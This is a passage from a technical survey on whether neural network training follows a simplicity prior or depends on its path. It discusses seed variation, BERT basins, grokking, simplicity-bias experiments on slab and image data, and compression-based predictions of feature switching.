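For the same reason, it is not surprising that networks tended to follow the rule with the shorter description, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni interpret as consistent with Solomonoff's theory. Their measure is a sensitive test of which rules a type of network tends to learn. Testing whether it tends to learn simple rules would require a measure of complexity that doesn't come from the same trained networks.

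### Colour and shape in a maze

In one reinforcement-learning experiment, the two rules are nearly equal in complexity for reasons unrelated to how the runs turned out. In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent and learns from rewards. Di Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem, apparently because they had learned to look for a colour rather than a shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents, usually 100 for each version of the task.

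Most of their agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many went to the line and others still went to the gem. A preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, since neither red nor green is yellow. The explanation is that an agent receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either. One that uses only the green grid can also detect a green line, but not a red line on a black background.

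Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 agents on a black background and offering them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, but many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both grids. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

"Look in the red grid" and "look in the green grid" are almost mirror images, so they should be about equally complex by any reasonable measure. Even an extremely steep simplicity prior would therefore predict a roughly equal split between them. The symmetry is not perfect, since agents that preferred the red line navigated somewhat less well, possibly because of the colours of other objects in the maze.

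The researchers could not explain the result of a further test. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid contains information about the goal. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. Both objects are fully visible in the red grid, so the agents must have differed in their response to shape or to the unfamiliar signal in the green grid.

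They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and found a few with unique habits. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A posterior with many improbable functions would produce occasional outliers like this. However, the researchers looked for unusual agents across 11 tests, and a search that broad would probably find something unique in any large group.

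### How common near-ties are

These experiments show that changing the data can create or remove a near-tie between rules. They cannot show how often near-ties occur in natural data, because the researchers chose the pairs of rules and often adjusted the data until both rules appeared. For any one pair, the range that produces disagreement between seeds can be narrow. In the single-example task, it lies somewhere between lengths 5 and 20, and in question formation a change of 1% in the declarations can matter. But a natural dataset leaves very many distinctions open at once, and some of them may fall within such a range by chance.

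The frequency of near-ties would be evidence about the prior. Suppose the gaps between competing rules in some natural dataset were spread evenly from −30 to 30 bits. Runs split more evenly than 90–10 only if the gap is within about 3.2 bits of zero, so they would split this evenly on about 11% of the distinctions. If the prior were a tenth as steep, all the gaps would shrink to between −3 and 3 bits, and runs would split this evenly on every distinction. Estimating the real share would require a sample of distinctions that were not selected for being difficult or for producing different results across seeds.

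## Whether the variation comes from the prior or from the path of training

Suppose that 80 of 100 runs learn the simpler of two rules. The posterior may give that rule 80% of the probability, with the runs sampling faithfully from the posterior. Or the posterior may give the rule 99.9%, with training getting stuck at the other rule in a fifth of the runs. Both cases produce the same counts, but only the second is compatible with a large gap in probability between the rules.

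The odds formula can cover both cases with one more term. Let r be the number of bits by which training favours the simpler rule beyond what the posterior would predict. Then

observed odds = 2^(d + r) to 1.

An 80–20 split means that d + r = 2. The gap d could be 2 bits, with training leaving the odds unchanged (r = 0), or it could be 10 bits with r = −8, in which case training multiplies the odds of the more complex rule by 256. Counting runs measures only the sum. To separate d from r, researchers need either a measurement of the posterior that does not rely on training or evidence about how runs reach their rules.

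### What path dependence covers

Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. Their definition groups several properties that they suspect, but have not shown, go together. Under high path dependence, runs settle early into distinct clusters and stay there. Features that develop early survive and affect which others can develop later, so a half-trained network is a good guide to the finished one. Under low path dependence, the order in which features develop makes no difference, and one could predict the result from a prior and the data alone. They also describe a misleading case in which runs differ for most of training, until a late component removes the features on which they differed.

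By this definition, almost any variation between seeds counts as path dependence, even variation from a procedure that samples the posterior perfectly. Such a procedure still needs random numbers, and different numbers can produce different rules whenever the posterior is spread over more than one rule. The argument about simplicity depends on the narrower question of whether runs end at each rule in proportion to its posterior probability, in which case r is zero.

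Replies to Hebbar and Hubinger's post disagreed about how common path dependence is. One commenter cited induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by looking up what came next the last time it appeared. They form suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures, though not in every architecture tested. This is good evidence that seeds do not affect everything. But when a component greatly improves a language model's predictions, there may be no alternative that works nearly as well, so its consistency is little evidence about which rule a run will learn when two fit equally well.

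Another commenter thought that some training processes probably depend on their path and others do not. The commenter added that low path dependence is hard to establish because it requires showing that two networks are equivalent on practically all inputs.

### Comparing runs by averaging their weights

One way to see whether two runs ended in the same region is to mix their weights. If networks A and B have the same architecture, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. For any fraction α between 0 and 1, a researcher can therefore build a third network with weights

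θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

and measure its loss. Repeating this for several values of α shows how the loss changes along the straight line from B to A. If it never rises above the loss at the ends, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. If it rises, a barrier separates them.

The barrier's height is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

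BH = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If both networks have a loss of 0.5 and the loss peaks at 0.8 between them, the barrier height is 0.3. This measure can miss a barrier inside a dip. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3, climbs back to 0.5 at the midpoint, falls to 0.3 again and ends at 0.5. The height is then zero, even though a hill of 0.2 separates the two low points. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the convexity gap, the greatest barrier height on any segment of the line.

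### Two basins among the BERT copies

Juneja and colleagues applied this method to the 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. They began with the five copies that did best on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS and the five that did worst. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low along lines between two good copies or two bad ones, but rose between a good copy and a bad one.

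They then measured the convexity gap between every pair of copies and grouped the copies by these gaps alone, without using the HANS scores. Two clusters emerged:

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 88 | 12 |
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on lexical overlap non-entailments | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the latter | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

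The larger cluster avoids the lexical overlap heuristic better but tends to rely on the constituent heuristic, which treats any complete phrase in the premise as entailed. A network has to represent phrases to use that heuristic. The smaller cluster behaves more as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Juneja and colleagues call the clusters syntax-aware and syntax-unaware, though the syntax-aware copies still got most of the lexical overlap non-entailments wrong.

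They also checked whether the barriers were an artefact of how the hidden units were ordered. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then produce a network that works badly. When they ran a procedure to match up the units, they found that those in the BERT copies were already aligned. The sharpness of a minimum also predicted HANS accuracy much less well than cluster membership did, so the bad copies were not simply the ones in narrower minima.

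Based on the means and standard deviations in the table, cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments, which is less than the description of the clusters suggests. Almost all of the remaining 71% is within the larger cluster, where low-loss lines connect copies that behave quite differently, so two networks in the same basin can learn different rules.

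On two other tasks, the pattern was weaker. Copies of BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions formed two clusters, but the clusters' mean scores on a test with rearranged words differed only slightly, at 0.436 and 0.424. Of 48 copies trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, only one lay outside the main basin. It generalised better than all the others, so the less common basin is not always the worse one.

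### Whether training traps a run

The basins could separate runs permanently or only slow them down. Juneja and colleagues examined the duplicate-question copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the boundary of the worse cluster tended to drift towards the better one, but those near its centre moved further in. At least some runs had therefore settled into a basin well before training ended, as Hebbar and Hubinger's account of high path dependence predicts.

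Even if runs commit to a basin early, r can still be zero. If runs entered each basin in proportion to its share of the posterior and then stayed, the final split would match the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, propose a version of this idea, the basin volume hypothesis, for networks trained from random weights. They define a basin as the whole region from which training leads to a particular low-loss area, so its volume determines how often a random starting point falls inside it. But fine-tuned copies of BERT don't start at random points, and their 88–12 split may reflect where the original BERT happened to lie relative to the boundary between basins.

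Better evidence comes from changing the training procedure. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned more copies, first training only the output layer and then the whole network. The first stage has no separate local minima, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from roughly the same place. The clusters almost disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. The architecture, data and pretrained weights were the same, so the two basins among the original copies must depend a good deal on the path of training.

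But removing the basins shifted the distribution of HANS scores only slightly, which fits the estimate that they account for less than a third of the variation in behaviour.

The difference in MNLI accuracy provides another, more tentative argument for path dependence. The smaller cluster was half a point less accurate on new MNLI examples, and if it also fitted the training data slightly worse, Watanabe's formula would give it a much lower posterior probability. With 100,000 examples, a difference of only 0.001 in average loss multiplies the odds by e^100, or about 10^43. MNLI is larger than that, so a sample from the posterior would almost never fall in the smaller basin unless the basin's geometry gave it an enormous compensating advantage, and the 12 runs that ended there would have failed to reach the favoured region. This argument needs a precise comparison of training losses. It also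 assumes that the formula holds exactly for networks that made only three passes through the data.

### Curved paths and the volume of each rule

Juneja and colleagues also searched for curved paths between the good and bad copies and easily found some along which the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant. The two basins are therefore parts of one connected low-loss region, separated only along straight paths.

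Networks partway along these paths did worse on HANS than those at the ends. Juneja and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds the better copies even though they lie in a region with many heuristic models. If heuristic models fill most of that region, sampling its weights uniformly would usually produce one. Training put 88 of the 100 copies in the better cluster, so it would then have to favour syntax more strongly than the posterior does. That would make r positive for the syntax-aware rule, whereas the usual worry about path dependence is that training misses a rule the posterior favours.

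A path cannot establish this, because it has length but no volume. In a space with many dimensions, small differences in width multiply into huge differences in volume. For example, a region that is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times its volume. BERT has more than 100 million weights, so the heuristic networks on the path could occupy a huge or a negligible region. Along the straight line between two bad copies, the loss on HANS fell well below its value at either end, so the worse basin also contains networks that generalise better than the ones training found there, at least by that measure.

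### Where the two groups diverge inside the network

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and the ten worst copies on the lexical overlap non-entailments. To locate the difference between the two groups, they joined the early layers of one copy in each pair to the later layers of the other, without any adjustment, and measured the combined network's accuracy on MNLI.

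Joining two copies in the early layers hardly lowered accuracy for any pair. When the first copy supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, joining a good copy to a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two copies from the same group still lowered it very little. A statistical comparison of the layers' activations also showed the divergence in this range.

Both groups thus appear to build similar features in their early layers and to differ in how the last few layers use them. That fits Lovering and colleagues' view that fine-tuning selects among features that pretraining has already made available. It doesn't show whether the selection depends on the posterior or the path, but it would make the posterior easier to measure, because a researcher could freeze the shared early layers and sample only the weights of the last few, where the choice between the rules seems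 to occur.

### Late switches between rules

Networks trained from scratch can change rules long after mastering the training data. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on question formation and tense inflection, using ten seeds for each depth and 300,000 training steps. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off and concluded that Transformers do not learn the hierarchical rule.

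For the best depth, average accuracy on withheld questions rose from below 40% at that stopping point to nearly 90% by the end of training. For tense inflection, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. The change resembles grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples.

The late switch is evidence against inferring the posterior from the first rule that fits the data. It also shows that the first rule a network learns need not be permanent, since these networks changed rules without any new contradicting data. Perhaps a low-loss path connected the two rules, as the curved paths between BERT copies suggest is possible. The fine-tuned copies trained for far less time, so it is unclear whether they would eventually have switched too.

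Longer training did not make all seeds agree. Murty and colleagues counted how many of the ten runs at each depth ever exceeded 80% on the withheld examples. Most runs did at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. The count includes any run that passed 80% and later fell back, which matters because Qin and colleagues found runs that oscillated between rules. In their question-formation experiments, agreement between seeds declined with further training.

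Timing alone could produce this disagreement. Suppose every run will eventually adopt the hierarchical rule and has the same chance of switching in each 1,000 steps. If half have switched by step 100,000, an eighth will still follow the linear rule at step 300,000. A researcher who stops there will see an 87.5–12.5 split, which is odds of 7 to 1, or 2.8 bits, although the long-run split is 100–0.

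If training samples from a posterior divided between rules, runs should keep switching in both directions while the overall split stays about the same. If runs are trapped, the split should also level off, but with hardly any switches. Recording each run's rule throughout a long training period would help distinguish these cases, but not conclusively, because runs could still be changing rules too slowly to notice.

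Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's computation matched a tree. Even the networks that failed on the withheld questions developed tree structures close to the correct grammar, and the depth that generalised best had the most tree-like computation. The failing networks had therefore learned much of what the hierarchical rule requires but did not use it to choose the auxiliary. Depth affects both the prior and the course of training, so comparing depths cannot establish which of them caused the difference in generalisation.

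### Learning in small pieces

One account of why training might miss the simplest rule is that each step of gradient descent reduces the loss on the current examples, so a network first learns whatever piece of a solution helps soonest. It usually keeps that piece and adds others to it. The result may be a collection of simple tricks, even if a single algorithm would have a shorter description.

A small calculation shows how this differs from a simplicity prior. Suppose one solution has two independent 12-bit parts, each useful on its own, and another has a single 18-bit part that is useless until complete. The second is 6 bits shorter, so a prior that halves with each bit favours it by 64 to 1. Random guessing would need about 4,096 tries for each 12-bit part, or 8,192 in total, but about 262,000 for the 18-bit part. The search finds the longer solution 32 times faster because it can keep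 the first part it finds while looking for the other. Gradient descent is far more efficient than guessing, but it also depends on partial progress.

There is good evidence that networks learn in stages. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on sequences generated from trees and controlled how far apart related symbols could be. The networks learned short-range relations first and then longer ones, level by level, but their final computation came close to the exact method for the task. So a network that learns in small pieces does not always end up with a collection of separate heuristics.

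Proponents of the low-hanging fruit account also trained a network on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to determine the label. The network learned to use both at comparable rates, as the account predicts, since each cue provides a separate way to reduce the loss. This result is weaker evidence against a Bayesian account than it seems, because a network that combines two cues can be more confident in the correct answer than one that uses a single cue. A posterior based on graded probabilities would also give more weight to that better fit.

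Seeds can also agree under this account. If one piece is much easier to learn than its rivals, every run will learn it first, and all the runs may end with the same rule even when the posterior favours a different one. Seeds should disagree mainly when two pieces are about equally quick to learn. Ties in learning speed need not coincide with ties in complexity, so neither agreement nor disagreement between runs would show that training follows a simplicity prior.

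### The near-Bayesian reply

Those who treat training as nearly Bayesian accept that gradient descent is greedy, but argue that this mostly determines how quickly the loss falls. They think where a run ends depends on how much of weight space each solution occupies, which is also Mingard and colleagues' explanation. In Scherlis and Belrose's description, the architecture already makes simple functions common, so the optimiser only has to sample fairly from low-loss weights.

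Even so, they think the strongest version, in which training samples exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. Exact sampling would take unrealistically long, and common optimisers favour some weights over others within a single basin. They instead endorse weaker versions, including the basin volume hypothesis, which concerns only how often training ends in each basin.

They also suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions by rescaling each weight's steps. If so, a network trained with Adam should learn the simpler of two rules less often than the same network trained on the same data with plain gradient descent. This result would separate part of r from d, since the prior is the same under both optimisers.

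*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gives a reason to expect better agreement on large datasets. Earlier experiments had conflicted. In some, randomly sampled weights that fitted the training data generalised poorly, while in others the regions that generalised well were much larger than those that generalised poorly. Pakman and colleagues noticed that these experiments had used training sets of different sizes, and they studied the sizes in between. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

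This supports the near-Bayesian view of test accuracy, but it may not extend to the choice between rules. More data can bring the two methods into closer agreement by ruling out the poor functions that random sampling found with less data. Ambiguous examples fit both competing rules, so adding more of them would not necessarily make each rule as frequent under training as under the posterior.

The reply is also weaker for fine-tuning. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* connects the basins to the length of pretraining. BERT received much less pretraining than RoBERTa, whose fine-tuned copies formed no clear clusters in Juneja and colleagues' tests. The post therefore predicts that models far from convergence when pretraining ends, as the largest language models were at the time, will be path-dependent when fine-tuned.

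The evidence for this is thin. Although the RoBERTa copies did not form clusters, the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT copies. Diender's RoBERTa copies also differed widely on passives. The absence of separate basins therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning will produce the same rule each time.

### Sampling the posterior directly

The decisive experiment would sample the posterior on an ambiguous task and compare how often each rule appears in the samples and in ordinary training runs, using the same network and data. The difference between the two log odds is r. If the posterior odds were known precisely, 100 training runs that split evenly between the two rules would give r to within about 0.6 bits.

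One way to sample is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of a controlled strength to each gradient step. After enough steps, the time it spends in each region matches the posterior, but the number of steps needed can be very large. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains why it matters whether the noise goes to zero before the training time goes to infinity, or after. A run without noise may remain in its first basin forever, while even a little noise eventually carries it across every barrier, so that it visits each basin in the right proportion. Real training has some noise but limited time, so it could resemble either case. A sampler also has limited time and could get stuck, so a researcher would need to start it from each rule and check that both sets of samples arrive at the same split.

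Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, have come closest to this comparison. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to enter than others. In their theory, the density of runs that settle near weights w is

p(w) ∝ e^(−L(w)/D),

where L is the average training loss and D measures how freely the weights move in that region. With m training examples and a flat prior over weights, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−mL(w)). The two agree if D = 1/m and diverge otherwise, so regions that differ in D can receive more or fewer runs than the posterior would assign them.

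They tested this on a toy dataset of points arranged in two interlocking crescents, comparing clusters of trained networks with samples from Langevin dynamics. Training favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, and the two matched only after an adjustment for how accessible each region was. This is direct evidence that r can differ from zero. But the clusters were groups of solutions to an ordinary classification problem, not rules that make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

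Measuring the volume of each rule's region would avoid the need to move between regions, but the measurement would have to be extremely precise in all but tiny networks. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of weights would reproduce the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model, with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Their method often gives only a lower bound on the volume, and the error would hide a 3-bit difference between two rules.

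Pakman and colleagues' method looks more promising for small networks. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy in binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. A researcher could replace the ordinary test set with inputs on which two rules disagree, such as the improperly nested bracket strings that Li and colleagues used. Among settings with perfect training accuracy, the counts would then directly give the posterior's split between the two rules. No published study appears to have done this on a task designed to fit two rules.

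## Experiments in which every run picks the simpler feature

In some tasks, changing the seed doesn't change the learned rule. Two features predict the label equally well, but every network relies on the simpler one and ignores the other. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) reports some of the most extreme results of this kind, using data where the difference in simplicity between the features can be stated exactly.

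### Slabs and straight lines

Each example in Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets had 50 coordinates and a positive or negative label, and any one coordinate was enough to predict the label. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in k separate bands. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. A linear coordinate needs one piece, a 5-slab coordinate four and a 7-slab coordinate six. They also randomly rotated the data so that no single input to the network contained a whole feature.

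They built a similar dataset from pictures by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR10. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and those in the other paired a one with a truck. A network could therefore learn to classify the images by digit, by vehicle, or by both.

To see which feature a trained network used, Shah and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time. They replaced its value in each test example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, which broke its connection with the label and left everything else unchanged. They then calculated the AUC, which measures how well the network's scores separate the two classes. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

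| Simpler feature | More complex features | AUC with the simpler feature scrambled | AUC with all the complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate | 49 5-slab coordinates | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab coordinate | 49 7-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Vehicle | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the third covers four standard image architectures and three pairings of digits with vehicles. In every case, scrambling the simpler feature reduced accuracy to chance or near chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The networks could have learned the complex coordinates, because they reached 100% accuracy on the synthetic data when the simpler one was missing. Further tests on synthetic data with other activation functions, optimisers and initial weight scales gave the same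 result.

For the pictures, the standard deviation of the AUC across runs was at most 0.03. It would have been about 0.15 if one run in ten had used the vehicles instead of the digits, so few or no runs can have done so. But the digits may also have fitted the data better. The two features were equally predictive in principle, but GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

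The second row of the table is the most informative for the odds calculation, because the features differ by only two linear pieces and the simpler one has 49 alternatives. If the runs sample the posterior, the simpler feature needs a 5.6-bit advantage over each alternative to appear in even half of them. It appears in all of them, so two extra pieces must correspond to a gap of more than 5.6 bits.

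### Ensembles and equally simple features

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which improves accuracy only if the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets, each small enough that a single fully connected network scored only about 75%.

In one dataset, all the coordinates were 5-slabs. Networks with different seeds relied on different coordinates, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. The other dataset combined 7-slab coordinates with a linear coordinate that was uninformative for half the examples. Every network relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of up to ten networks still scored 75%. Averaging networks cannot add a feature that none of them uses, which is one reason researchers have developed training methods that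 reward disagreement between networks.

The odds calculation predicts this contrast, since runs should split between features that are equally simple and agree when one feature is much simpler. A researcher might have inferred a weak simplicity prior from the first dataset alone, or a sharp one from the second alone. But both experiments used the same kind of network, so the difference more likely came from the features.

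### When the simpler feature predicts less

Networks trained on the second ensemble dataset used the linear coordinate even though it was a much worse predictor than the alternatives. Shah and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with 40,000 training examples and a linear coordinate that was uninformative for 10% of them. A network using only that coordinate could reach 95% accuracy, while one using any single 7-slab coordinate could reach 100%. For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. All six networks still relied on the linear coordinate, with test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%.

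This is a problem for the claim that training finds the simplest function that fits the data, even though it looks like an even stronger preference for simplicity. The linear coordinate contains no information about the labels of about 4,000 training examples, so a function built on it needs about 4,000 extra bits to get them all right. A function built on a 7-slab coordinate needs only five more linear pieces, which surely take far fewer bits to describe. Yet the networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data, so they had memorised most of the exceptions.

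A simplicity prior over complete functions should have favoured the 7-slab coordinate here. The Bayesian account could still hold if memorised exceptions lower a function's prior probability far less than their description length suggests. The more natural explanation is that the networks learned the linear coordinate first because it reduced the loss soonest, then corrected the remaining errors one at a time. All the networks would then agree because they learned in the same order.

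Shah and colleagues also proved a result that supports this explanation. Their proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data whose first coordinate equals the label. The second coordinate is 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1, at random, for positive ones. It averages zero in both classes, so a straight-line rule can't use it, although two cuts would separate the classes perfectly. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the first coordinate exceed those on the second by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The proof concerns the early steps of gradient descent, so it does not depend on how much of weight space each solution occupies.

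In a further experiment, training started from a mixture of random weights and the weights of a network that already relied on 7-slab coordinates. The training data also contained a perfectly predictive linear coordinate. The final network used only the linear coordinate when at least half of the mixture was random, but otherwise kept some of its reliance on the slabs. Ordinary seeds never start near such a network, so they can all lead to the same rule even when the learned rule depends on the starting point.

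### Which visual cue networks use

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared more than two features at once. They used pictures of squares, ellipses and similar simple figures that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training set these cues always changed together, so each predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained every combination, so the network's answers to a small blue triangle, for example, would show whether it had learned to classify by scale, colour or shape.

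Scimeca and colleagues trained three architectures from ten random initialisations each, and all three relied mainly on colour. A feedforward network and a vision Transformer used almost nothing else, while ResNet20, a convolutional network, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not among the predictive cues, the networks relied mainly on scale.

The result was less extreme for photographs of faces. The networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age, but no cue dominated. The three cues together did not fully account for the networks' accuracy on the training combinations, so the networks probably also used something the researchers had not labelled.

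Ten unanimous runs give a lower limit of only 1.5 bits on the gap, or about 3.3 bits if one pools all 30 runs and assumes the same gap for each architecture. To measure complexity separately, Scimeca and colleagues trained versions of ResNet20 on one cue at a time and looked for the smallest that could learn the labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough. This order matches the order of preference.

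The number of weights doesn't measure complexity in bits, but the differences are so large that a prior with a ≈ 1 would predict complete agreement between runs. A prior hundreds of times less steep would also predict agreement, so the experiment supports a simplicity bias but doesn't show how sharp it is.

Scimeca and colleagues then tested how easily a network could leave a solution. They trained networks to use a particular cue, disturbed their weights by various amounts, and retrained them on the ambiguous data. Networks that began near a colour solution returned to colour even after large disturbances. Networks that began near a shape, scale or orientation solution kept their cue after small disturbances but moved towards colour after larger ones. This fits the idea that colour solutions fill much more of weight space, although the distance a network can move in a few directions doesn't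 reliably indicate volume. As with the slab data, a network could keep a more complex rule if it started close enough to one.

### Difficulty and reliability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether one could predict which feature a network would prefer before training it. They passed pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture through untrained image networks, then fitted a linear classifier to the internal activations. Colour was the easiest feature to recover, followed by shape and then texture. After training on pictures in which two of the features predicted the label equally well, colour was again easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture.

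These experiments used fixed initial weights, so the results do not show how consistent the preference for the simpler feature is across seeds. They also measured which features could be recovered from a network's activations, which may differ from the features it uses to produce its answers.

A second experiment directly tested which feature networks use. Each input had 32 binary digits, half for an easy feature and half for a difficult one. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature but not the difficult one, which required an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions holds). The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. Over five runs per setting, the networks on average relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

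Making the complex feature more reliable than the simple one allows experiments to measure gaps in prior weight that are too large to measure by counting seeds. Predicting a label with a feature that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per example, compared with 0.72 bits at 80%. Over the experiment's 256 training examples, this gave the complex feature a total advantage of about 65 bits. If the networks were sampling a posterior with well-calibrated probabilities, the simple feature must have had more than 65 bits of extra prior weight. Five unanimous runs on fully ambiguous data would have given a lower limit of only 0.3 bits.

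The 65-bit figure is reliable only if those assumptions hold. A network that memorises its training examples does not give calibrated probabilities, and greedy learning would also favour the easy feature.

### Predicting when networks switch

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this trade-off between simplicity and reliability into a numerical prediction. In their theory, a network relies on whichever feature gives the shortest total description of the training labels. The total has a fixed part, L, for describing the rule, and a part that grows with each example the rule predicts imperfectly. If e is the average number of bits needed per example, a network should switch from the simpler rule S to the more complex rule C when the number of examples reaches

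N* = (L(C) − L(S)) / (e(S) − e(C)).

For instance, a rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example should take over at 10,000 examples.

Their pictures combined a handwritten digit, a colour and a small watermark. The task was to decide whether the digit was above or below five. Colour was a simple but less reliable cue. The watermarks could be more reliable than the digits, but a network had to memorise a bank of patterns to use them. The researchers could make this harder by enlarging the bank. They estimated L for each feature by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative.

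The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings tested. Larger watermark banks delayed the switch from digits to watermarks, as the theory predicts. More data moved networks from colour to digits in one experiment, and from digits to watermarks that might be useless on other data in the other.

This design can also measure the steepness of a prior. If networks sampled a posterior with steepness a, they would switch at a × N* examples instead of N*. The observed switch points were close to N*, which would put a near 1 under this measure of complexity. That is far steeper than the 0.08 implied by the single-example experiments, where the description lengths depended on the same networks whose choices they were meant to explain.

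A prior that steep also predicts a very abrupt switch. In the case with 10,000 examples, seeds should split more evenly than 90–10 only between about 9,968 and 10,032 examples. But Marty and colleagues saw networks move gradually from one feature to the other. They suggest that a network near the switching point may use both features in part, which their theory does not allow for. Sorting many seeds by feature at each dataset size would show whether individual networks combine the features or whether some have switched and others have not.

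### Measuring simplicity before looking at the choice

It is easy to argue in a circle by concluding that colour is simpler than shape because every network prefers it, and then citing that preference as evidence that networks prefer simple features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and that earlier researchers therefore used partly artificial data in which features are easier to define.

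The slab data avoid circular reasoning because the number of linear pieces follows from how Shah and colleagues constructed each coordinate. For the joined pictures, they assumed that digits are simpler than vehicles. That assumption is very plausible, but the experiment can't independently confirm it.

The maze experiments show that a consistent preference may not reveal which feature is simpler. The agents' preference for a yellow gem over a red line seemed to show that colour is simpler than shape, but it weakened when the line was green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the results for the two lines were much more similar when they replaced the textured backgrounds with black ones. They suspect that the textures were unevenly distributed among the colour channels, so the runs with red lines may have agreed because of the backgrounds.

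Hermann and Lampinen took their measurements on untrained networks, and Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before fine-tuning, so neither measure depends on which feature the network ends up using. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the extractability measure to language models trained with rewards. Scimeca and colleagues and Marty and colleagues trained networks to measure complexity, but on one feature at a time, so a preference between features could not affect the result.

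Still, these measures may reflect how easy a feature is to learn more than how short its description is. Marty and colleagues' estimate of L is largest for features that take many examples to learn, and Scimeca and colleagues' smallest successful network must be one that gradient descent can train. If ease of learning determines both the measured simplicity and which feature a network uses, the two will agree whether or not networks have a simplicity prior.

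A rule with a short description can still be hard to learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) tests this with elementary cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of zeros and ones according to each cell and its two neighbours. Eight bits can specify any such rule. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Models trained on small datasets fitted the examples but rarely learned the rule. With more data, they took longer to fit the examples and eventually could not do so within the training budget. A preference for short programs would therefore favour Rule 150 even though a preference for easily learned features would count against it.

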